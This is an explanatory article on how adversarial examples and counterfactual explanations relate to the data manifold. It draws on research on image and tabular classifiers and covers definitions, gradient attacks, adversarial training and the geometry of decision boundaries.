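# Adversarial examples and on-manifold explanations: why attacking a model and explaining it are different goals

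## Adversarial examples, counterfactual explanations and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A counterfactual explanation shows a person the closest input that would have received a different decision, to explain the decision the model made. Nearly the same calculation produces both, but the results often look very different. Researchers usually explain the difference using the data manifold, the thin region of the space of possible inputs that they assume real data lie on or near.

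In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to sort portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into "blond" and "not blond". It sorted 94% of the test portraits correctly. They then made two altered versions of one "not blond" portrait, and the network classified both as "blond" with about 99% confidence. The first, an adversarial example, differs from the original only by faint, unstructured noise, and a person sees the same face with the same hair. The second, a counterfactual, has visibly blond hair, while the face and background stay roughly as they were. They found the counterfactual by searching through a generative model, a network that turns lists of numbers (codes) into realistic images.

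The noisy version shows that the network can reach the same confidence with no blond hair in the picture. Anyone who saw only the blond-haired version would miss this and conclude that the network responds to hair colour.

### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. Its decision is the class with the highest score. The input is a list of numbers. For example, the standard test set CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel. Each image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 axes. This space is called the input space, and almost every point in it is an image that looks like television static.

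The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates it with a toy lender that uses two features, salary and number of pets. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is just below the boundary and could cross it by earning €1,000 more or by acquiring two more pets. The boundary is a line when there are two features, but with 3,072 features it is a surface that can't be drawn, and researchers explore it mainly through gradients.

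The gradient of the score for class *t* at input *x*, written ∇*fₜ*(*x*), has one entry per input value. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that value alone increases. The gradient points in the direction where the score increases fastest. It is also the simplest feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its part in a decision.

Whether a change is "small" depends on how one measures it. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single value. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives an L∞ norm of 8/255 as the most common limit for CIFAR-10, which means each brightness value may change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. An attack that changes all 3,072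 values by the full 8 steps moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7, while two random points in the same space are typically about 22.6 apart.

The noisy faces are much nearer to their originals in pixel distance than the blond-haired ones are. Dombrowski and colleagues measured an average L2 distance of 2.84 for adversarial examples on CelebA and 19.10 for counterfactuals, compared with roughly 41 between an altered portrait and the "not blond" portraits in general. They measure closeness along the data manifold because the noise would be the better explanation if "closest alternative input" meant closest in pixels. They point out that a slightly rotated handwritten digit can be a large pixel distance from the original even though the change is tiny in any sense that matters to a reader.

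### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth surface generalised to any number of dimensions. A sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because two coordinates are enough to fix a position on the sheet. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, call the dimension of the manifold (here two) the intrinsic dimension and that of the surrounding space (here three) the ambient dimension. The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far lower than the ambient dimension.

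For images the hypothesis has some intuitive support. Random pixels almost never make a picture, and slightly adjusting the brightness or contrast of a real picture gives another plausible one. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of several image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. This works because the number of points within radius *r* on a *d*-dimensional surface grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*. They estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they counted, 9 to 26 for CelebA, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 values each. As a check, they ran the estimator on artificial dog pictures from a generative model with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. Salvatore and colleagues, using a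 related method, estimated about 20 dimensions for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class.

These figures do not prove that a manifold exists, since the estimator assumes one. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from on or near a manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) also reports that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces rather than forming a single manifold. Class labels are a good proxy for these pieces, and estimated dimension varies widely between classes in five of the six datasets examined. This does not undermine claims about an image's immediate surroundings, which depend only on the piece containing that image. It is a bigger problem for a search that must move along the manifold from one class to another, since the two classes may lie on separate pieces. For example, changing hair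 colour within a set of portraits seems safer than changing an image of a cat into one of a truck.

At any point on a manifold, tangent directions run along the surface and normal directions stand at right angles to it. A small step in a tangent direction turns one realistic image into another, as when a digit rotates slightly. A step in a normal direction leads to something that would not occur as real data. Changes of this kind include pixelation and strong blur, by the analysis in *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images. Any change δ to an input *x* is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part:

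δ = δ_T + δ_N, with δ_T in the tangent space at *x* and δ_N at right angles to it.

The split into tangent and normal parts is unique. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) use it to score feature attributions by dividing the length of the tangent part by the length of the whole vector. The score is 1 for a vector that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one at right angles to it. As a baseline, they give the score of a random vector in *d* dimensions, which is about √(*k*/*d*) on a *k*-dimensional manifold. With *k* = 20 and *d* = 3,072, this is 0.08. A change unrelated to the data is therefore almost entirely normal to the manifold, so finding that an attack points "mostly off the manifold" means little unless its score is compared with 0.08.

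The tangent space is also only a flat approximation. Where the manifold curves, a long enough step in a tangent direction leaves it too.

Adversarial examples can be regular or on-manifold. A regular adversarial example, such as the noisy portrait, is limited only in how much it changes the original input, so it can leave the manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic input, close to a correctly classified one, that the model gets wrong although the true label has not changed. An example would be a natural-looking portrait of a dark-haired person that the network labelled "blond" after a slight change of lighting.

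### The shared optimisation problem

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning through a legal question, what a person is owed after an automated refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have sufficed. To compute such statements they adapted an objective that, in Freiesleben's notation, also yields adversarial examples:

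minimise over *x′*:  *d*(*x*, *x′*) + λ · *d′*(*f*(*x′*), *y*_des)

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* is the altered input that the search varies, and *d* measures the distance between them. The model is *f*, and *y*_des is the desired output, which is "loan approved" for the applicant and the wrong class for an attacker. The distance *d′* measures how far the model's output is from *y*_des, and the weight λ sets how much *d′* counts relative to *d*. When λ is small, the best solution is to leave *x* unchanged. Wachter and colleagues repeatedly solve the problem with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target.

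The search for an adversarial example or a counterfactual explanation holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on fixed data. Both kinds of search can use the same formula, and researchers disagree about whether they produce the same kind of object.

The formula has no term for the manifold, and this can produce implausible results even with three features. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race (coded 0 or 1), earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the nearest inputs that would yield an average prediction. With plain L2 distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance by each feature's spread brought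 the grades back into a plausible range. The researchers concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is, and cautioned that counterfactuals could not reliably explain decisions about images without a better description of the images' structure.

### Gradient attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

For a neural network, the simplest way to look for such an *x′* is to follow the gradient:

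1. Start from the original image *x* and choose a target class *t*.
2. Compute the gradient ∇*fₜ*(*x*) of the target's score.
3. Take a small step along it, replacing *x* by *x* + η∇*fₜ*(*x*), where η is the step size.
4. If the attack has a size limit ε, pull the image back inside that limit, and keep every pixel within the legal brightness range.
5. Repeat until the target's score passes a threshold.

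Dombrowski and colleagues made the noisy portrait with a loop of this kind on raw pixel values, without the size limit and with a threshold of 0.99. The loop has no explicit distance term, but it stays near the original because it starts there and takes small steps. The result is therefore close to the original, but not necessarily the closest image that reaches the threshold. This is acceptable for an attack, but Freiesleben argues that it is a defect in an explanation, because a needlessly distant alternative may include changes that were irrelevant to the decision.

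Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly no matter what change is made within the limit ε. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Salvatore and colleagues cite a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. The attacks can move an image in any direction in pixel space, whether tangent or normal to the data manifold, so a score of zero does not show whether the model also fails on realistic images.

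Adversarial training is the main remedy. At each round of training, the attack runs against the current network, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the network assigns the attacked images their original labels. In symbols, it seeks the weights *w* that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*f_w*(*x* + δ), *y*),

the loss on the worst change of permitted size, where *y* is the correct label. The result is a robust model, with the qualification that it is robust to the kind and size of change it trained on. The method also presumes that no change within ε alters what the image really shows.

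### A manifold that nobody has

All these definitions treat the manifold as given, but Bordt and colleagues note that its exact properties are unknown for real images. Each study therefore uses a substitute. Theoretical work assumes a manifold with convenient properties and derives the consequences. Other researchers build one. Bordt and colleagues trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used its output as a new dataset. By construction, this dataset lies on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space, and they could compute its tangent directions exactly. However, the data are no longer the original digits, and the approach works less well on richer images because the best generative models of this kind need codes almost as long as the images themselves.

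The remaining option is to approximate the manifold from samples. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) take an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the dataset and extract the principal directions in which they vary. They use these directions to certify predictions made by majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. A certificate guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that the prediction stays the same throughout a region around the image. The standard method adds noise equally in all pixel directions and certifies a ball, whereas theirs adds noise in proportion to the variation among the neighbours and certifies an ellipsoid stretched along the directions in which they vary most. On 100 test portraits, with the noise setting at 0.5, a smile detector kept a certified accuracy of 92% under their method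 and 45% under the standard one, although the same setting does not mean equally large disturbances in both methods. Their approach also assumes that pixel distance identifies the right neighbours, which they consider more plausible for aligned portraits than for raw natural images.

The substitutes differ even in their number of dimensions. Pope and colleagues estimated at most 26 for both CelebA and CIFAR-10, while Niazi and colleagues keep up to 500 directions around each CelebA portrait, and Bordt and colleagues used a 144-dimensional approximation for CIFAR-10. With 144 dimensions instead of 20, the tangent share of a random change rises from 0.08 to 0.22, so part of what one study would count as leaving the manifold would count as movement along it in another.

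## Conceptual analysis: are an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation the same thing?

An attacker and a person seeking an explanation can run the same search to answer different questions. The attacker wants to know whether a set *S*(*x*) of allowed inputs, such as all images within a distance ε of the original *x*, contains at least one that the model gets wrong. The person seeking an explanation wants to know which differences between *x* and other inputs that occur in practice would change the model's decision.

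One example is enough for an attacker, even if it is strange and would rarely occur naturally. An explanation has to describe a difference that would change the decision, such as £15,000 more income, and one example is seldom a complete explanation. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on. In their experiment with law students' grades, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students. Someone who saw only a white student's result might wrongly conclude that the network ignored race.

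### Closest possible worlds

The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from philosophy. David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Wachter and colleagues replaced possible worlds with inputs and measured closeness with a distance function. They noticed that researchers already had tools for this search, including DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters an image's class and whose result they called "a counterfactual by a different name".

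They nevertheless thought that adversarial examples made poor explanations, for two reasons. One was the choice of distance. Standard attacks make tiny changes to a great many values, whereas people can only take in a few changes at once. As a starting point they recommended

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature *k* typically lies from its median. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce solutions in which most features stay the same, and dividing by MADₖ makes it cheaper to change a feature that varies widely anyway. Their other reason was that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

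Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They answer the first with an attack that changes a single pixel, which is usually enough to make a network choose at least one wrong class. The change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but it still explains nothing. They answer the second with adversarial images that still fooled networks after researchers printed and photographed them with low-quality cameras, and they find it odd to call such images impossible.

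The single-pixel attack shows that sparsity is not enough for an explanation. The printed images are less decisive, because "possible" can mean two things here. A printed attack is physically possible, so anyone defending a system has to plan for it. But it may still be something the ordinary source of the data would never produce, and Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. The data manifold concerns what that source produces, so a printed attack can physically exist and still be off-manifold.

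### Meaning and purpose

Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent but differ in what the changed features mean to people. A loan applicant understands "income", but people learn little from hearing that a photograph would have received another label if one pixel had been redder. Improving the calculation cannot supply the missing meaning, because a list of pixel values and a list of meaningful features are both just vectors. Browne and Swift suggest looking for that meaning inside the network. For example, an image might have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been active at 0.87 instead of 0.32. This approach would require units with stable meanings, and they acknowledge that some units respond to cats, foxes and cars alike.

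Freiesleben objects that attacks also exist for data whose features everyone understands. In lending, for example, researchers have asked experts which features they consider irrelevant and then changed those, so that nobody would notice the manipulation. Other researchers have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images without interpreting any units inside the network. Similarly, the individual pixels in the blond-haired portrait made by Dombrowski and colleagues mean nothing, but a viewer immediately understands the change as a whole. Browne and Swift are therefore probably right that an explanation must be intelligible, but meaningless input features do not make something an adversarial example.

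Purpose is another candidate for the dividing line. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers and argued that the terms are not interchangeable because people want different things from the results. Attackers usually want a change that nobody notices and an error that the model makes with high confidence. Applicants want advice that they can follow. Verma and colleagues build these wishes into the objective:

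minimise over *x′* in *A*, maximise over λ:  λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) + *g*(*x′* − *x*) + *l*(*x′*; *X*)

Here *y′* is the desired output and *A* contains only changes the person could make, which excludes becoming younger. The term *g* penalises changing many features, and *l* penalises moving away from the training data *X*. Two routes across a decision boundary illustrate the last term. The shorter route ends outside the data manifold, while the longer one follows it. Both endpoints receive the desired decision, and *l* can make the longer route preferable.

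People usually have these preferences, but when Verma and colleagues published their review, only 11 of the 29 counterfactual algorithms they tabulated had any mechanism for keeping the result near the data. Freiesleben adds that the purposes can overlap. A fraudster may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect, and an applicant may want a counterfactual to learn how to deceive the bank. He argues that a definition should not depend on the user's intent.

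*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) returns to the older "possible world" test and proposes probabilistic definitions of both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. On this view, a counterfactual has explanatory value because it is realistic and differs from the original in ways a person can observe.

### Misclassification as the dividing line

Freiesleben proposes two differences that hold whatever the user wants. The model must get an adversarial example wrong, while it may get a counterfactual right or wrong. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. For a fixed model *f*, an original input *x* and a distance *d*, he defines the terms as follows:

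- An **alternative** to *x* is any *x′* with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative with *d*(*x′*, *x*) < ε.
- A **counterfactual** is an alternative for which *d*(*x′*, *x*) is as small as possible.
- An input *x′* is **misclassified** if *f*(*x′*) differs from its true label, which usually comes from human experts.
- An **adversarial** is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

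These definitions concern points in the input space and don't require them to be intelligible. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand.

His main argument against treating the two as identical uses an imaginary perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one. Starting from an image of a handwritten 3, a search for the closest input with a different label might return a similar-looking 9. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. Since a perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two cannot be the same kind of object.

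The argument works only if adversarial examples must be misclassified by definition, as Freiesleben requires. Browne and Swift's formula contains no true label, so even with a perfect classifier it would return the same input to an attacker and to someone seeking an explanation. But an attacker would have no use for a correctly labelled 9, which is a good reason to accept Freiesleben's condition. The argument does not show that the counterfactual would be a good explanation, because the closest alternative could be a figure halfway between a 3 and a 9, on which experts disagree. Such a figure would have no true label, so the perfect classifier could give it any label.

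Freiesleben illustrates the distinction with a bank's model that rejects a loan applicant. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have received the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. She could attack the model by declaring two more pets than she owns. The model has learned from past loans that pet owners repay more often, perhaps because pets are expensive and their owners tend to earn more. The bank would struggle to check how many pets she has, so she gets the loan although nothing about her has changed.

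Lecture slides from a group at LMU Munich, SLDS LMU's *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, use "two more pets" as an example of both an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation. An applicant who is told "you would have received the loan with two more pets" learns something true and useful about the model, which gives her grounds to complain, and the attack works because of the same fact.

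The example also shows that "true label" is ambiguous. Another applicant with the same salary may really own those extra pets, and the model would receive the same numbers for both applicants. Under Freiesleben's definition, those numbers have a single true label. If most honest applicants with these numbers repay, approval is the correct label for the numbers but may still be wrong for the applicant who lied.

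Browne and Swift identify a deeper difficulty, which arises when an institution lets a model decide loans or bail. The model's output then determines the decision, so there may be no independent truth for the model to get wrong, as there is when it identifies the object in a photograph. If there is no such truth, no input would meet Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example.

In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) imagine a panel of human experts who review each case and can overrule the model. Their reason is that European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. The panel's verdict serves as the true label, so an applicant who follows advice that changes only the model's output will still be refused. They therefore look for "non-adversarial recourse",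 meaning advice that changes both the model's output and the experts' verdict.

They also observe that existing algorithms for attacks and for counterfactuals do not check whether the model misclassifies the result. In their experiments, the choice of model and of distance often mattered more than whether an algorithm was designed to attack or to explain. More accurate and robust models gave less adversarial advice. These findings support Freiesleben's claim that the shared formula does not determine whether the result is an adversarial example or a counterfactual explanation, so an algorithm's name is a poor guide to which of the two it produces.

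### How close is a counterfactual?

Freiesleben considers closeness the less important of his two differences, but it causes more problems for explanations along the manifold. He requires an explanation to stay close to the original input so that it leaves out irrelevant changes. Suppose one approved alternative differs from the applicant only in salary, and another, slightly further away, also changes her gender from female to male. If the bank shows her the second, she will think gender affected the decision when it did not. An attacker would not mind the extra change, and may even prefer examples further past the decision boundary because they tend to work on other models too.

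When distance is measured pixel by pixel, this requirement favours the wrong portrait. Suppose a noisy portrait and a blond-haired one both change the decision. The noisy one is typically closer to the original, and when it is, the blond-haired one is not a counterfactual under Freiesleben's definition. The noisy one fits the definition better, and it is also adversarial.

A better distance measure might reverse the ranking, and Freiesleben discusses comparing a network's higher-level features instead of pixels. He doubts this would be enough. Adversarial images look almost identical to their originals, so any distance that matches human judgement should also count them as close. He suspects that adversarial examples arise partly because models have not learned the concepts people use, which no choice of distance would fix. Excluding the noisy portrait therefore requires a further condition,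 such as staying on the manifold, and his definition of a counterfactual has no such condition.

Researchers have not settled on his terminology. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, still treats adversarial perturbations as a kind of counterfactual. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which uses counterfactuals to train models, explicitly departs from the misclassification criterion and distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change. Its search moves from the original input towards a counterfactual, and the most altered version still within a size limit is saved and used as an adversarial example. This is convenient for training because one search supplies both. Because the definitions differ, "adversarial example" can refer to a small change in one paper and to an error in another.

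### When the methods return the same input

How much the two overlap in practice is partly a mathematical question. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares three pairs of methods. Two pairs compare the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues with an attack, which is DeepFool in one pair and a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner in the other. None of these three methods is designed to stay on the manifold. The third pair is C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and the natural adversarial example attack (NAE), both of which search through the codes of a generative model.

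For the first two pairs, they assume that the model's score is linear near the original input, so that *f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*, where *w* is the gradient. The counterfactual search minimises (*f*(*x′*) − *s*)² + λ‖*x′* − *x*‖², where *s* is the target score and λ now weights the distance. The change δ that solves this problem simplifies to

δ = (*s* − *f*(*x*)) · *w* / (‖*w*‖² + λ).

DeepFool's step is δ = −*f*(*x*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖². This step and the counterfactual change both point along the gradient and differ only in length. If the target is the decision boundary (*s* = 0), they become equal as λ shrinks to zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack also moves along *w*, by an amount the attacker sets, so suitable settings give the same result.

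When the boundary is flat, the shortest way to it is at right angles, and any method that minimises straight-line distance must go that way. Adversarial and counterfactual methods that minimise this distance should therefore agree. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper limits on how far apart the outputs of the two kinds of method can be. The limits are smaller when the original score is already near the target.

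The two generative methods solve the same problem if they share a generative model and its encoder, which turns inputs into codes, and if C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. Their searches may still stop at different codes. The outputs are then at most *L*(*r*₁ + *r*₂) apart, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances from the input's code at which the two searches succeeded, and *L* is the largest factor by which the generative model can stretch a distance.

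The researchers then tested the methods on three datasets: Adult, with 48,842 people whose income the model predicts; COMPAS, with 10,000 criminal defendants; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applications. No result broke the theoretical limits, although for neural networks they had to calculate the limits from a local linear approximation. On Adult and COMPAS they also compared which features each method changed most, using a rank correlation. A value of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The average correlations for neural networks were:

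| Dataset | Counterfactual method | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | NAE (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS | C-CHVAE (generative) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Adult | Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Adult | C-CHVAE (generative) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The methods group by how they treat the manifold, not by whether their designers meant to attack or explain. C-CHVAE agrees almost perfectly with an attack that also uses a generative model, and much less with the attacks that ignore the manifold. The grouping is weaker for logistic regression, a linear model, where every correlation on the Adult dataset is between 0.80 and 0.95.

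Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. They cannot tell from their results, because they compared the outputs of counterfactual methods and attacks with each other and not with true labels. A method called an attack may have produced applicants who deserved the better decision. To make the comparison fair, they also let every feature change, although real advice to an applicant would hold some features fixed. All three datasets are tables, and the two kinds of method might agree more on tables than on images.

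### Off-manifold and adversarial are different properties

Whether an input lies on the manifold and whether the model classifies it correctly are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **On the manifold** | An applicant who really has a higher salary and one loan fewer, whom the model approves and who repays | A natural portrait of a dark-haired person in slightly different light, which the model labels "blond" |
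| **Off the manifold** | A dark-haired portrait with faint random static, which the model still labels "not blond" | The same portrait with calculated noise, which the model labels "blond" |

The portrait with random static belongs in the bottom row because a random change points almost entirely away from the manifold. If the model still classifies the portrait correctly, the static is no use to an attacker, so leaving the manifold is not sufficient for an adversarial example. It is not necessary either, because an adversarial example can lie on the manifold, as in the top right cell. Experiments on data with a known manifold have found such examples.

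Some off-manifold inputs fit neither column because they have no true label. Freiesleben distinguishes meaningless inputs, such as an applicant with a negative number of pets, from unrealistic ones, such as an applicant with five million. The students whose race was 0.3 in Wachter and colleagues' experiment belong with the meaningless inputs. If experts cannot say what the right decision would be, the model cannot get it wrong, so the input is not adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. Realistic inputs can also lack a true label when experts disagree about them.

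The noisy portrait does have a true label, because anyone can see that the hair is dark. So looking realistic is also different from lying on the manifold, and this distinction helps with a disagreement about where adversarial examples are. Wachter and colleagues place adversarial images slightly outside the space of real ones. Freiesleben replies that the dangerous examples are often realistic inputs that the model has not seen, and that truly unrealistic ones are further away. A photograph with faint calculated noise can fit both descriptions, because it looks like an ordinary photograph but its exact pattern of pixels would not occur in one.

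An attacker needs an input that the model gets wrong (the right-hand column), whether it is on or off the manifold. Someone who wants to know how the model treats real cases needs an on-manifold input (the top row), even if the model classifies it correctly. An input in the top right cell serves both purposes, because the model gets it wrong and the mistake could affect a real person. A filter that rejected every off-manifold input would not stop it, and a counterfactual method that stays on the manifold can still return an input that the model gets wrong.

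In practice, a search through pixel space usually ends in the bottom right cell, while the same search on tabular data often does not. Freiesleben attributes this to the amount of empty space around realistic images and the large distances between images of different classes. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to lie where the model had little training data. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relationships, and models trained on it often extrapolate better. Freiesleben's account explains why there is so much room for errors off the manifold, but it does not show that the decision boundary is closest in those directions.

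## Geometric theory: why the smallest harmful change tends to leave the manifold

The location of the decision boundary depends on the classifier's weights. Around any image there is far more space off the data manifold than on it, but this alone does not put the boundary closer in the off-manifold directions. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary in each direction can be calculated exactly.

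### A linear classifier in 100 dimensions

Suppose every input has 100 coordinates, but real data vary only in the first one and have zeros everywhere else. The data manifold is then a straight line, with one tangent direction and 99 normal directions. Inputs with a positive first coordinate belong to class A and those with a negative one to class B. A linear classifier computes the score

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

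and chooses A when the score is positive. If every weight is 1, the classifier makes no mistakes on real data, because the score of a real input is just its first coordinate.

Now take *x* = (2, 0, …, 0), which has a score of 2. A search that stays on the manifold can change only the first coordinate, and must lower it from 2 to 0 to reach the boundary. The distance is 2. A search through the full space can go straight to the boundary along the weight vector, and the distance is

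|*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖ = 2 / √100 = 0.2.

This shortest step lowers each of the 100 coordinates by 0.02. The first coordinate then contributes 1.98 to the score, and the other 99 together subtract 1.98. Since every coordinate changes by the same amount, the 99 off-manifold coordinates account for 99% of the step's squared length.

A random step is just as far off the manifold, since the tangent component of a random vector is also about √(1/100) = 0.1 of its length. But a random step of length 0.2 typically changes the score by only about 0.2, a tenth of the change required for the attack. The attack works because its changes in all 99 normal directions move the score the same way.

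For any linear classifier, let *w*_T be the part of the weight vector that runs along the manifold and *w*_N the part at right angles to it. When the manifold is flat and passes through the origin, as here, the two distances are

along the manifold: |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*_T‖  in the full space: |*f*(*x*)| / √(‖*w*_T‖² + ‖*w*_N‖²).

The smallest change therefore leaves the manifold whenever *w*_N is not zero, and lies mostly off it when *w*_N is longer than *w*_T.

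A second classifier with weights (1, 0, …, 0) gives every real input the same score as the first. Its on-manifold counterfactuals are also the same: "the decision would have changed if the first coordinate had been below 0". The two classifiers differ only on inputs off the manifold. The counterfactual correctly describes how both treat real data, but it doesn't show the first classifier's 99 extra weights. The attack reveals those weights, although they don't affect any decision about a real input.

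### Why training leaves the unused weights alone

One might expect training to remove weights that do nothing useful. A standard training objective for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−*y* *w* · *x*)), where *y* is +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

−*y* · *s* · *x*,  with *s* = 1 / (1 + exp(*y* *w* · *x*)).

Training on an example adds a multiple of that example to the weights. Every example has zeros in its last 99 coordinates, so the last 99 weights keep their starting values, even with more data of the same kind.

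Training increases the first weight, which makes the others matter less. However, *s* shrinks exponentially as the score grows, so the first weight soon grows very slowly. Suppose all training examples have a first coordinate of 2 or −2, all weights start at 1 and the step size is 1. After 1,000 steps, the first weight is about 4.1 and the boundary is 0.77 away from *x*. Moving the boundary to a distance of 1.4 takes roughly 74 million steps.

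More generally, a smooth function's values on a manifold do not determine its slope in the normal directions. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, prove a result of this kind for the internal states of language models. They add that regularisation (pressure during training towards simpler solutions) and limited capacity also shape what a trained network does off the manifold, so its behaviour there is not arbitrary.

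### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) developed a theory of this effect for linear classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples, since tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels, so extra pixels don't help the attacker. They trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten 3s and 7s, and trained another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about the same change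 per pixel.

They measure a classifier's vulnerability by comparing it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average is closer. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, the strength of the adversarial examples equals the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. When the angle is near 0°, crossing the boundary takes a change roughly as large as the difference between the classes, but near 90° a tiny change is enough. In the 100-dimensional example, both averages lie on the first axis, so the angle is arccos(0.1), or about 84°.

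Tanay and Griffin then consider how tilting the boundary towards some direction *z* affects accuracy. If the data have no variance along *z*, no data point changes class at any tilt below 90°, and very few do if the variance is small. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in the original direction and 10⁻⁶ along *z*, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. A boundary that almost touches the data can therefore have nearly the same test accuracy as one at a safe distance.

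This proves that badly tilted classifiers exist, but not that training produces them. In experiments with support vector machines, Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt depended on regularisation. Strong regularisation moved the classifier towards the nearest-centroid solution. With very little regularisation, the boundary tilted along low-variance directions to fit the training data more closely. They regard the resulting adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting, because a less tilted classifier would have been at least as accurate.

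*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) links tilting to explanation by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the decision boundary. If the boundary no longer tilts along low-variance directions, the gradient should lie closer to the image manifold, and an attack that follows it should produce more realistic changes.

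### The space around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study how large a region a classifier must label correctly to be robust. They treat each class as a manifold of dimension *k* in a space of dimension *d*, and call *d* − *k* the codimension. A classifier resists all changes up to size ε only if it is correct throughout a "tube" containing every point within ε of the manifold. This tube has *d* dimensions even when *k* is small.

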